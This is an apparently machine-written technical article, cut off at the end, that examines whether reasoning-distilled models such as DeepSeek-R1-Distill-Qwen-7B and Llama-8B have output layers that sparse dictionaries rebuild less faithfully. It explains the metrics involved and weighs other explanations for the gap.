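# Does reasoning distillation make a language model's output layer harder to decompose?

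## How a language model produces words, and what reasoning training changes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its last step is the output layer, a table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token it could write next. Researchers who want to know what a model is computing often rely on this table because it links the model's internal numbers to words. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) split the output layers of eight models into simpler parts. The rebuilt layers preserved predictions less well for two of the models than for most of the others, and both had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. The test did not include the checkpoints from which those two models started, so it is unclear whether the reasoning training caused the gap. This matters for oversight because many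 current models get reasoning training, and if it makes the output layer harder to take apart, tools that depend on that layer will explain less of what those models do.

### From hidden state to probabilities

A model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector called the hidden state for each position in the text. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. The next token depends directly on only one of these vectors, the last layer's hidden state at the last position.

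The model first normalizes that vector. Qwen2.5 models use a step named RMSNorm, as the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Next comes the output layer, also known as the unembedding matrix, the LM head or the readout. It has one row per token. By the dimensions that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for Qwen2.5-7B, that makes 152,064 rows of 3,584 numbers, or about 545 million weights, 7% of the model. The score of a token v, its logit, is the dot product of the normalized hidden state h with that token's row w_v:

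logit_v = h · w_v

A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

Suppose a model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The text so far is "She patched the software and closed the", and the last hidden state is (1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, so with all gains at 1 the normalized state is h = (0.2, 1.4). Let the row for "bug" be (1, 2), the row for "ticket" (2, 1.5) and the row for "door" (3, −1). The logits are then 3.0, 2.5 and −0.8, which give probabilities of 61%, 37% and 1%.

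The difference between two logits is called their margin. The margin between "bug" and "ticket" is h · (w_bug − w_ticket) = 0.5, which makes "bug" e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as "ticket". Softmax probabilities depend only on the margins, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them.

A word's logit is the dot product of its row in the output layer and the state h computed by earlier layers, and training can change either one. The logit of "bug" can rise relative to that of "ticket" because the row for "bug" changed or because h did. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the average logit of words such as "wait" is much higher in reasoning-distilled models than in their base models (the checkpoints from which training started). A change in h alone could produce this difference, so it does not show that the output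 layer itself changed. Much of the evidence on reasoning training has the same limitation.

The logit lens takes the hidden state of a middle layer, normalizes it and multiplies it by the output layer, as if no further layers followed. Researchers read the top-scoring tokens as a rough sign of what the model has computed by that layer. Fitted lenses first transform the state with a map estimated from a text corpus, then apply the same output layer.

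### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a model represents a feature, such as "this is about software", as a direction in the space of its vectors. A space of 3,584 dimensions can hold at most 3,584 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model stores more features than that by using directions that overlap.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A vector carrying only the first feature at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference. But a vector carrying the first two features, both at strength 1, gives a reading of only 0.5 along each of their directions, instead of 1. So the arrangement works well as long as few features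 are active at once.

In the output layer, these vectors are the rows. Qwen2.5-7B has 42 times as many rows as dimensions, so its rows must overlap whatever the model has learned. Superposition concerns the underlying features, which nobody can observe directly. Overlapping rows alone don't establish it, because they could all be mixtures of a modest number of features.

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover them. It is a learned set of directions, usually larger than the number of dimensions, from which each vector has to be rebuilt using only a few. The standard tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder. In the form that Baek and Tegmark give, it computes W_dec ReLU(W_enc x): an encoder matrix turns the vector x into feature strengths, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a decoder matrix adds up the corresponding directions. Training minimizes the squared error of the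 rebuilt vector plus a penalty for using many features. Most researchers feed it hidden states. Feeding it the rows of the output layer instead yields a dictionary for the weights themselves, in which each row is

w_v = μ + (a few directions, each times a coefficient) + residual

Here μ is the mean of all rows, and the residual is the part the dictionary does not reconstruct. The mean adds the same amount to every logit, so unlike the residual, it cancels out of every margin.

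Decomposing an output layer means rebuilding its rows from a few readable directions while keeping the model's predictions. The rebuilt rows can look close to the originals and still fail to preserve those predictions. Suppose we return to the toy rows, leave out the mean, and allow each row only one direction. Suppose also that "bug" and "ticket" share the direction (0.6, 0.8), which one might label "software work".

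| Token | Original row | Rebuilt row | Squared length rebuilt | Original logit | Rebuilt logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug | (1, 2) | (1.32, 1.76) | 97% | 3.0 | 2.73 |
| ticket | (2, 1.5) | (1.44, 1.92) | 92% | 2.5 | 2.98 |

The dictionary captures well over nine-tenths of both rows, yet the rebuilt layer now ranks "ticket" first because the margin was small and the two residuals pushed it the same way. Allowing a second direction per row would repair the ranking but make each token's explanation longer. The layer has become "harder to decompose" if rebuilding it with the same number of directions per row now changes more of the model's predictions. This can happen because the rows changed or because the hidden states now produce smaller margins between tokens.

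### What each kind of training rewards

A base model is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples. At each position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token in the example. If that token is "bug" in the toy case, the loss is −log 0.614 ≈ 0.49. The loss would be zero only if the model assigned the token a probability of 1.

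The gradient for token v's row of the output layer is (p_v − y_v) h, where y_v is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. A training step moves each row against its gradient, so it pushes the "bug" row toward h with weight 0.39, and the "ticket" and "door" rows away from h with weights 0.37 and 0.01, before the optimizer rescales the step. The largest pushes go to tokens that the examples contain and to their close competitors. A fine-tuning set with an unusual mix of words will therefore push the rows unequally.

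Reasoning distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a smaller model, the student, on reasoning traces written by a stronger one, the teacher. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek et al., 2025) classes DeepSeek's version as black-box distillation, in which the student learns only from the teacher's text. In older forms of distillation, the student also matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. In DeepSeek's version, the student is trained only to raise the probability of the token the teacher wrote at each position, including those in false starts and second thoughts.

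In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of copying a text, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes a method called GRPO, which samples 16 answers to each question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift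 a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek's first experiment rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a required format, which put the reasoning between two tags. As training went on, the model used words such as "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check" five to seven times as often as at the start, although the rewards did not require any particular wording. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. These words appear far more often in such reasoning than in ordinary prose, which is a reason to suspect that training a student on it might reshape some rows of the student's output layer. However, the student could learn the same habit entirely in its earlier layers.

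### How DeepSeek made the two students

The question concerns two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek trained the first from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized for mathematics, and the second from Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a stage of reinforcement learning could have improved the students substantially, and leaves that to others. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which others trained from the Qwen student using RLVR. It solves 69.8% of the problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, compared with 55.5% for the Qwen student.

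DeepSeek had a practical reason to distill, because doing so produced higher scores than running RLVR directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The RLVR model averaged 58.45 on four reasoning benchmarks, while a distilled model of the same size averaged 71.55, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025).

The training set had 804,745 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces. For these, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from an intermediate checkpoint of R1, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and came partly from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The usual description of the whole set as R1's output is therefore slightly inaccurate.

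Mathematics and code make up three-quarters of the examples. Their traces average 6,000 to 7,400 tokens, compared with 1,400 for general examples, so they account for about 92% of the roughly 4.3 billion tokens. The share of tokens is the relevant figure here because every token contributes separately to the training of the output layer.

DeepSeek went through the data two to three times in batches of 64, which is roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates if each example filled one place in a batch. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, started at 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the Qwen student and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the Llama student, and fell gradually to a tenth of that. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, where DeepSeek tried both methods, it used a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for distillation, thirty times the 2 × 10⁻⁶ it used for reinforcement learning (RLVR). This gap is a reason to expect distillation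 to change the weights more, although the learning rate alone doesn't determine how far they move.

Judging by the recipe, the output layer was very probably trainable in both students. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model, which usually means training all of it, and the recipe mentions no frozen layers or add-on weights trained in place of the originals. Only a comparison of student and base weights can show how much the output layer's rows changed.

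Many small models save parameters by using one matrix as both the output layer and the input embedding, the table that turns incoming tokens into vectors. This is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) describes separate matrices as more common at several billion parameters and above. In a tied model, training that changes a token's input vector also changes how the model scores that token, and the two effects are hard to separate.

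Neither pair of models has this complication. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the 7B model as untied (the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models are tied), and the Math version shares its architecture. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) lists Llama-3.1-8B as untied, and He and colleagues describe both students' output layers as untied too. Results about these output layers may not apply to the input side, because a token's input vector and its output row are largely at right angles in untied models, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026).

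The base of the Qwen student is the Math checkpoint, although *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes the student as essentially Qwen2.5-7B with reasoning data added. Comparing the student with the general model would mix the effect of distillation with that of the earlier specialization in mathematics. DeepSeek's release notes also mention slight changes to the students' configurations and tokenizers, so the tokens behind matching rows need to be checked before computing the difference between the student's output layer and its base's.

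## What was found when output layers were split into sparse features

Besides the two DeepSeek students, He and colleagues tested three Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, two Gemma-4 models from Google, and Ministral-3-8B-Base from Mistral. Each of the eight models had its own sparse dictionary. The study did not include the students' base models, so any evidence for an effect of distillation comes from comparing the students with the other six models.

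### How Sparse Readout Prism takes an output layer apart

The method first puts all rows on the same scale. It subtracts the mean row μ from each row w_v and divides the difference by its length a_v:

x_v = (w_v − μ) / a_v

Every row is scaled to length 1, so a given relative error adds the same amount to the training loss whether the row was originally short or long.

A sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild the scaled rows from a dictionary of directions. This one is a TopK autoencoder, which computes a strength for every direction, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore fixes the number of directions per row in advance, rather than penalizing the use of many. The main results use k = 256 and a dictionary with 32 times as many directions as a hidden state has numbers. The Llama student's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, so its dictionary has 131,072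 directions, and each row may use 0.2% of them.

Training runs for 20,000 steps and minimizes both the error in the rebuilt rows and the "prism loss", which is the error in the logits those rows produce on real hidden states. He and colleagues give the prism loss a weight of only 0.001 and phase it in after 70% of training. In a trial on Qwen3.5-9B, this late start reduced the error on the top token's logit from 6.4% to 3.8% and left the fit of the rows unchanged. The paper describes the dictionary as fitted to the weights alone, which is slightly inaccurate because the prism loss also uses hidden states.

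Multiplying each rebuilt row by a_v and adding μ returns it to the original scale. Whatever is still missing is the row's residual r_v. The margin between two tokens A and B then splits into

h · (w_A − w_B) = Σᵢ (z_A,i − z_B,i)(h · dᵢ) + h · (r_A − r_B)

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and z_A,i is the coefficient of token A's row on that direction. Each term of the sum is one feature's signed contribution to the margin, in logits. A feature contributes a lot only if the two rows differ on it and the hidden state has a large component along its direction. The equation holds for any dictionary, however bad, because the residual contains everything the features miss, so the important quantity is the size of the residual.

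The paper's main example uses the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect", which makes "bug" about 700 million times as likely. The features contribute +20.43 in total and the residual contributes −0.06, so the dictionary accounts for the margin to within 0.3%. The features that contribute most have top tokens related to defects, crashes and debugging, and none of these features relates to insects.

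In a prompt about insects, the features that support "bug" over "error" are those whose strongest tokens are "mosquito", "bee" and "beetle". The row for "bug" and its coefficients are the same in both prompts, and only the hidden state, and therefore the products h · dᵢ, has changed. The fit is looser in the insect prompt, with a residual equal to 18.5% of the margin.

One can also try to read such a margin without a dictionary, by listing the tokens whose rows lie closest to the direction w_bug − w_insect. When He et al. did this, they got mostly variants of the two words, such as "Bug", "bugs" and "insects". The first tokens about faults in general, such as "debug" and "glitch", appeared at ranks 13 to 17.

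The leading features fit in a readable figure, but they don't fully explain a score. Across six of the models, the median number of features that together carry 80% of a score's contributions ranges from 65 to 107. A smaller feature budget, k, would shorten the explanation but make the reconstruction less accurate. When He and colleagues cut k from 256 to 64 on Qwen3.5-2B and kept the dictionary the same size, about half of its directions were not used for any token, and the share of the rows' variance that the dictionary reconstructed fell from 80% to 68%.

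The exact directions of the features also depend on the training run. He and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Qwen3.5-2B from different random starts. A typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.33 with the closest feature in another dictionary (1 would mean the same direction). However, the lists of tokens that two dictionaries grouped with a given word overlapped 13 to 15 times as much as the lists for unrelated words. A label such as "software defects" therefore describes a group of tokens that tends to recur across runs.

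### Three ways to measure the fit

Row explained variance is the share of the rows' variance around their mean that the dictionary reconstructs. At k = 256, it is between 83% and 89% for all eight models, which is normal for this kind of fit. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% to 92% for related dictionaries that follow an output layer through pretraining.

A high share of explained variance does not by itself show that a dictionary has found structure that tokens share. Ministral's output layer has 131,072 rows and its k = 256 dictionary has 131,072 directions, so the dictionary could in principle store every row separately and explain all the variance. He and colleagues warn in the model card published with the dictionaries that high row explained variance alone does not justify claims about features.

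Two further numbers test the rebuilt layer as a predictor. He and colleagues took hidden states from C4, a corpus of ordinary web pages, and computed the next-token probabilities once with the original layer (p) and once with the rebuilt one (q). Top-token agreement is the share of states for which both layers rank the same token first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved:

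KL = Σ_v p_v log₂(p_v / q_v)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and the paper gives its median over the states. In the toy output layer from the previous section, if only the rows for "bug" and "ticket" change, their probabilities go from 61% and 37% to 43% and 56%. The divergence is 0.10 bits, so the top token can change even when the divergence is small, if two candidates are close.

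To measure coverage, He and colleagues scored about 1,350 individual margins for each model on fixed prompts. In one prompt, a note gives a password as blue and an update changes it to red. The margin is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". A margin counts as covered if the rebuilt layer gives it the right sign and an error of less than half its size. The toy margin of 0.5, rebuilt as −0.25, fails both tests. The same error of 0.75 on a margin of 4 would pass.

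Pooled over six models, the average error is about 0.7 logits whether the margin is small or large, so coverage rises from 23% for margins below 0.5 logits to 97% for margins of 2 logits or more.

### The gap

These are the results for all eight models at k = 256.

| Model | Row explained variance | Top-token agreement | Median KL (bits) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 87.7% | 89.1% | 0.135 | 75.4% |
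| Qwen3.5-2B | 84.7% | 88.7% | 0.136 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.7% | 90.0% | 0.105 | 81.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B-Base | 88.8% | 90.4% | 0.087 | 77.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 76.0% | 0.489 | 71.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.8% | 75.4% | 0.434 | 75.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83.4% | 33.3% | 6.37 | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% | 73.6% | 1.22 | 70.1% |

The coverage figures for the two Gemma models come from a slightly different scoring procedure. For the Qwen3.5 models, that procedure gave figures 0.2 to 2.8 points lower than those in the table.

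The most informative comparison is between the Llama student and Ministral. Both have hidden states of 4,096 numbers and an untied output layer, and both got a dictionary of the same size. Each dictionary reconstructs 88.8% of the variance in the output layer's rows. But the rebuilt layer gives the same top token as the original 90.4% of the time in Ministral and only 75.4% in the Llama student, and the median KL divergence is five times as large in the student. The errors in the student's rebuilt rows therefore change its predictions more.

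The Qwen student and Qwen3.5-2B have nearly the same row explained variance (84.4% and 84.7%), but the student's top-token agreement is 13 points lower and its KL divergence is 3.6 times as large.

The gap also appears at the stricter budget of k = 128, where the dictionaries for these models are half as wide. The Llama student and Ministral again have similar row explained variance (79.6% and 80.6%), but the student has much lower agreement (72.5% against 88.5%) and higher KL divergence (0.536 against 0.130 bits). The Qwen student and Qwen3.5-2B show the same pattern, with explained variance of 70.9% and 71.2%, agreement of 69.5% and 85.8%, and KL divergence of 0.777 and 0.261 bits. The dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B explains only 62.1% of row variance, the least of any model at this budget, but still preserves 84.6% of top tokens. Even at k = 256, both students have lower agreement than the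 Qwen3.5 models and Ministral do at k = 128.

The table has no error bars for agreement, which depends on how the dictionary was trained. Three runs on Qwen3.5-0.8B that differed only in their random start gave 87.5% to 89.1%. Dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for Qwen3.5-2B with different preprocessing reached only 80.5% to 84.8%, four to eight points below the table's figure. In an appendix, the three Qwen3.5 models reach 82% to 84% on 10,000 C4 passages, compared with 89% to 90% in the main results. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The students' 75% and 76% are still below the lowest of these figures, although each comes from a single dictionary per budget.

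### How the students do on individual margins

The difference in coverage is much smaller. The Qwen student has the lowest coverage of the six non-Gemma models, at 71.6% (95% confidence interval 69.4% to 73.8%). The Llama student's coverage, 75.1%, is close to Qwen3.5-0.8B's 75.4%, and the Llama student's confidence interval overlaps with Ministral's.

The two measures can diverge because coverage concerns only chosen pairs of tokens, and in six cases out of ten the margin between them is at least 2 logits. To preserve the top token, the rebuilt layer has to keep it ahead of every other token in the vocabulary, including the runner-up, which may be very close. The coverage threshold is also generous, at 50% relative error. On a similar set of margins, the median relative error is 13% to 15% for the students and 7% to 9% for the Qwen3.5 models and Ministral. So the students' margins are less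 accurate, but most of the extra error is too small to push a margin past the threshold.

He and colleagues also tried to rebuild the same margins with six simpler methods. Two approximate the direction between two tokens from its 128 nearest rows, one by regression and one by a weighted average. Three group the rows into clusters and rebuild each row from the cluster centers. The sixth, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps only the 256 directions along which the rows vary most. The sparse dictionary beats all six on every model. It leads the best of them by 13.7 points on the Qwen student and 12.7 on the Llama student, in the middle of the range for the other models (8.9 to 17.3).

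All six simpler methods do worst on the Qwen student, so its low coverage is unlikely to be caused only by how the sparse autoencoder trained on that model. Results for the Llama student are mixed. The best clustering method covers 62.4% of its margins, about as many as for Ministral and more than for any of the Qwen3.5 models. PCA covers only 10.5% of the Llama student's margins and 8.4% of the Qwen student's, compared with 33.8% for Ministral. In both students, then, the margins depend unusually little on the main directions of variation among the rows. This is a property of the output layers and the hidden states they receive, and it doesn't depend on any sparse dictionary.

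### Tests of the features themselves

A layer could be hard to rebuild in full and still have features that mean what they appear to mean. To check this, He and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the final hidden state. If the feature's direction dᵢ has length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h − (h · dᵢ) dᵢ

They then measured the margin again with the original output layer and compared the change with the feature's predicted contribution. For each model, they tested about 260 margins, using each margin's ten largest features and ten random directions as a control.

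The test works as well on the students as on any other model. The r² between predicted and measured changes is 0.918 for the Qwen student and 0.934 for the Llama student, compared with 0.829 to 0.926 for the other four models. For random directions, it never exceeds 0.06. The changes in the students are also close to the predicted sizes. Their margins move 1.08 and 1.13 times as far as predicted, while those in the Qwen3.5 models move 1.34 to 1.69 times as far. These figures include only covered margins, but adding the rest changes r² by less than 0.02.

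This result is compatible with the low top-token agreement. Removing dᵢ lowers the margin by (h · dᵢ) times the component of w_A − w_B along dᵢ, whereas the predicted drop is (h · dᵢ)(z_A,i − z_B,i). The actual and predicted drops agree whenever the other features and the residual have little overlap with dᵢ. A large residual that has little overlap with dᵢ doesn't affect this test much, but it can still change which token comes first. The ablations show that the features found in the students are as trustworthy as those in other models, but they don't measure how much the dictionary leaves out.

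He and colleagues also tested whether features can distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, using CoarseWSD-20, a set of 20 such words in contexts labelled by meaning. For each meaning, they picked the eight features whose contributions in the training contexts most distinguished it from the word's other meanings. They then assigned each new context to the meaning whose eight features contributed most. Accuracy, averaged over meanings so that common ones don't dominate, was 90% for Qwen3.5-2B, 92% for Qwen3.5-9B and 80% for the Llama student. With shuffled labels, it was about 41%.

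The Llama student's lower score is hard to interpret. Seven of the words take more than one token in its vocabulary, so its result covers 13 words and 16,785 contexts, while the Qwen results cover 20 words and 33,566 contexts. The prompts also suited the student less well, since the ambiguous word had a median rank of 1,131 among its possible next tokens, compared with 174 for Qwen3.5-2B and 10 for Qwen3.5-9B. A simple classifier with access to the whole hidden state scored 92% on the student and 96% and 97% on the Qwen models, so part of the gap exists before the dictionary is applied. Using eight features instead of the whole state lowers the score by 12 points on the student and by 5 to 6 on the Qwen models. The larger drop could mean that the student's output layer takes more features to describe, but the different set of words could also explain it.

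The Qwen student's features also did about average in an editing test. He et al. used five profane words to select features, subtracted those features from the final hidden state, and measured how much less likely other profane words became. They compared this with subtracting the average of the five words' rows, at four edit strengths. The features did better at all four strengths on Qwen3.5-2B and worse at all four on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. On the Qwen student, the average row did better at two of the four.

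### Large gaps without reasoning distillation

Gemma-4-E2B fits worst with the idea that reasoning distillation causes the gap. It is not an R1 distillate, yet its rebuilt layer preserves only 33% of top tokens, with a KL divergence of 6.37 bits. Gemma-4-E4B preserves 73.6%, which is also below both students. Gemma models pass each logit x through 30 tanh(x/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This doesn't change the order of the logits, so it can't account for the lost top tokens.

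For Gemma-4-E2B, increasing the budget from k = 128 to k = 256 raises row explained variance from 71.4% to 83.4% but lowers top-token agreement from 62.3% to 33.3%. The output layer is the same in both cases, so the drop must come from the dictionary. In their model card, He and colleagues describe the Gemma dictionaries as provisional and withhold the agreement and KL figures, which appear in the paper.

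A poorly suited dictionary can also reconstruct the rows well but predict tokens poorly, so this combination is not specific to distillation. On Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues took the dictionary trained with k = 256 and allowed it only 128 directions per row at test time. It still rebuilt 81.6% of the variance in the rows, compared with 62.1% for the dictionary trained with k = 128. But top-token agreement fell from 90% to 73.8%, and the KL divergence rose to 0.425 bits, both close to the Llama student's values.

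None of this makes the students' gap an artifact, because their dictionaries ran at the budget they were trained for and agreement improved with the larger budget, unlike in Gemma-4-E2B. But the recipe came from a search on Qwen3.5-9B, and it may suit some output layers better than others.

He and colleagues suggest that a wider spread of row lengths in the students helps explain the gap. They note that the students differ from the comparison models in architecture, tokenizer and pretraining as well as in later training. Because the pattern appears in students from two base families, they call post-training "a plausible contributor", but say that comparing a base model with its own distilled version would isolate the effect further. The comparison models also differ from one another: the model card from He and colleagues lists Ministral as a base checkpoint and the Gemma models as instruction-tuned.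 The paper labels Qwen3.5-9B a base model too, although its checkpoint name lacks the "Base" suffix that Ministral's has.

If the same recipe preserved only 75% of top tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama student's base model, distillation would not be needed to explain the student's result. If it preserved 90%, most of the gap would have arisen while DeepSeek trained the student.

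## Other explanations for the gap, and the comparison that would separate them

The dictionaries rebuild the rows of the Llama student and of Ministral equally well, yet the student's rebuilt layer changes far more predictions. This is possible because row explained variance depends only on how long the residuals are, while the error in a token's score also depends on where they point:

error in logit_v = h · r_v = |h| × |r_v| × cos θ

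Here θ is the angle between the hidden state and the residual. Suppose the residual has length 0.2 and the hidden state has length 10. The error is zero if they are at right angles, and 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.0 logit if cos θ is 0.5. Row explained variance is the same in both cases. With an error of 1.0 logit, a token that scored 0.8 logits above the next-highest token could end up 0.2 below it, even if the other token's score is exact.

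In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, which would make the error in this example only 0.03 logits. Large errors therefore suggest that hidden states point along directions the dictionary captures poorly. The PCA result from the previous section fits this, since the main directions of variation among the rows cover far fewer of the students' margins than of Ministral's. However, the hidden states may have pointed along those directions before DeepSeek did any distillation.

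The prism loss only partly guards against such errors. As He and colleagues define it, it penalizes only the error in the top token's logit at each sampled state. This leaves out errors in the logit of the second-ranked token, which is the one most likely to overtake the top token.

A wider spread of row lengths could also lower the students' agreement. The method restores each row's original length after fitting, so a row three times as long ends up with a residual three times as long for the same relative error.

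The gains in the final normalization could also contribute to the gap. In *Learning to Read Out*, an October 2026 study of output layers during pretraining, He and colleagues point out that one can multiply a coordinate's gain by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of the output layer by the same number without changing the logits. This does change the rows, and therefore any dictionary fitted to them. A coordinate with a gain of 10 and row entries around 0.1 affects the logits as much as one with a gain of 1 and entries around 1, but it contributes a hundredth as much to the variance of the rows, so a dictionary that minimizes row error will mostly ignore it. Two models could therefore differ in top-token agreement just because they split the scale differently between gains and rows. Multiplying each column by its gain before fitting would remove this difference.

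### Close calls between tokens

The students might also face more near-ties between the top two tokens. The dictionary fails mostly on these because its errors are about equally large at every margin. At the smallest margins, He and colleagues report that the dictionary covers 23%, while regression on neighboring rows, the best simpler method on most models, covers only 5.7%. On ordinary web text, the rebuilt Qwen3.5 layers preserve the top token at 82% to 84% of all positions, but at 97% to 100% of positions where it leads by at least 2 logits. On hand-written prompts for the Qwen3.5 and Gemma models, the rebuilt layers keep the top token ahead of the fifth-ranked token 94% of the time, but ahead of the runner-up only 82% of the time.

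So a model with flatter predictions would lose more top tokens even if its rows were no harder to rebuild. Measuring KL divergence doesn't rule this out, because KL divergence also rises near a tie. In a choice between two tokens, an error of 0.75 logits produces a divergence of 0.10 bits if the tokens were tied and 0.01 bits if one led by 4 logits.

By a rough calculation, near-ties could explain the whole gap only if the students lacked a clear leader, meaning a top token ahead by 2 logits or more, at about one-third to two-thirds of the positions where a model like Ministral has one. The calculation assumes that rebuilt layers preserve the top token in 98% of states with a clear leader and in 68% of the others. For agreement to fall from 90% to 75%, the share of states with a clear leader would then have to fall from 73% to 23%. The 98% is close to what He and colleagues measured, but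 the 68% is a guess. If it were 50% instead, the share would have to fall from 83% to 52%. Either drop seems large for ordinary English text, although nobody has published the students' margins there.

The results on the fixed prompts suggest, though not conclusively, that near-ties don't explain the whole gap. On about 1,850 margins per model, the students' rebuilt layers get the sign right 92% to 93% of the time, compared with 95% to 96% for the Qwen3.5 models and Ministral. The students' median relative error is also about 1.5 to 2.2 times as large, even though He and colleagues add 0.5 logits to every denominator in that measure to keep near-ties from dominating. Either larger errors or generally smaller margins would produce this pattern. The average error per model ranges from 0.43 to 1.22 logits, and the models' logit scales also differ.

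### Text, base model, vocabulary and dictionary settings

He and colleagues took the hidden states for dictionary training from WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, using up to 128 positions from each of 2,000 passages per model. The prism loss uses these states, and they also influence which rows the autoencoder trains on. Half of the draws are uniform over the vocabulary, and half favor tokens that often appear among the model's top eight predictions on those passages, so tokens typical of mathematical reasoning will come up less often. The evaluation text is also ordinary English, so the students were not tested on an unfamiliar kind of text. But a model trained mostly on long solutions to mathematics problems may make flatter predictions on an encyclopedia article than in the middle of a proof. Its rebuilt layer could do better on reasoning traces, or worse if the rows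 for words like "wait" are poorly fitted.

The Qwen student's result is hard to interpret because its base model was trained heavily on mathematics. A 2025 study of how models and people judge the similarity of words, *Cat, Rat, Meow*, had the same problem with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen students. Similarity judgments read from the 7B student's hidden states were right 71% of the time, compared with 80% for its written answers. *Cat, Rat, Meow* speculates that long reasoning reduces the need for easily decoded hidden states, but notes that the base models' training in mathematics could also be responsible. That result concerns hidden states, and the same caution applies to the output layer. Mathematics training can't explain the Llama student's equally low agreement, though, because its base is a general model.

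Dictionary capacity doesn't explain the gap either. The Qwen student's output layer has 1.3 rows for every direction in its dictionary, and the Llama student's has about one, like Ministral's. The model host FriendliAI lists 248,320 rows for Qwen3.5-9B, or 1.9 per direction, so by this measure the students' output layers should be easier to decompose than Qwen3.5-9B's. The budget of 256 directions per row is also the same fraction of the hidden state's width in the Llama student, Ministral and Qwen3.5-9B.

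Some of the comparison models have tied output layers, whose rows also serve as input vectors, and this might make the rows easier to rebuild. The 2B model is one of them, according to AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5-2B*, a copy of the model's documentation. Ministral's output layer is untied like the students' and still reaches 90%, so tying can't be the main reason for the gap. The tokenizer is harder to rule out, because it determines which strings get a row and neither student shares a tokenizer with a comparison model.

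Chance in dictionary training affects agreement, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Two dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B, trained with the same settings but different seeds, reached 80.7% and 84.8% agreement, a difference of about four points. The gap between the Llama student and Ministral is 15 points. However, comparing seeds would not reveal a systematic mismatch between the training recipe and the students' output layers, which is possible because He and colleagues tuned the recipe on a Qwen3.5 model.

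Agreement around 70% also occurs in models with no reasoning training, so it does not by itself indicate distillation. Pythia is a family of research models from EleutherAI that has had only pretraining. In *Learning to Read Out*, the rebuilt output layers of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B preserve 70% and 69% of top tokens at the end of training, less than the rebuilt layer of either student. Their dictionaries explain 86% and 81% of the row variance. The comparison with the students is loose, because each Pythia dictionary covers 32 checkpoints and about two-thirds of the test predictions are in Russian, which made up little of Pythia's training data.

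### The Qwen3.5 models are reasoning models too

The comparison group includes models trained to reason. None of the three Qwen3.5 checkpoints that He and colleagues list has the "-Base" suffix that Qwen gives its pretrained versions. Qwen describes the 4B weights without that suffix as post-trained, and it describes the 9B weights the same way in documentation reproduced by Mirai. According to FriendliAI's copy of the documentation, Qwen3.5 models generate thinking text by default before they answer. AlphaNeural lists scores for the two smaller models in a "non-thinking" mode, which implies that they also have a thinking mode.

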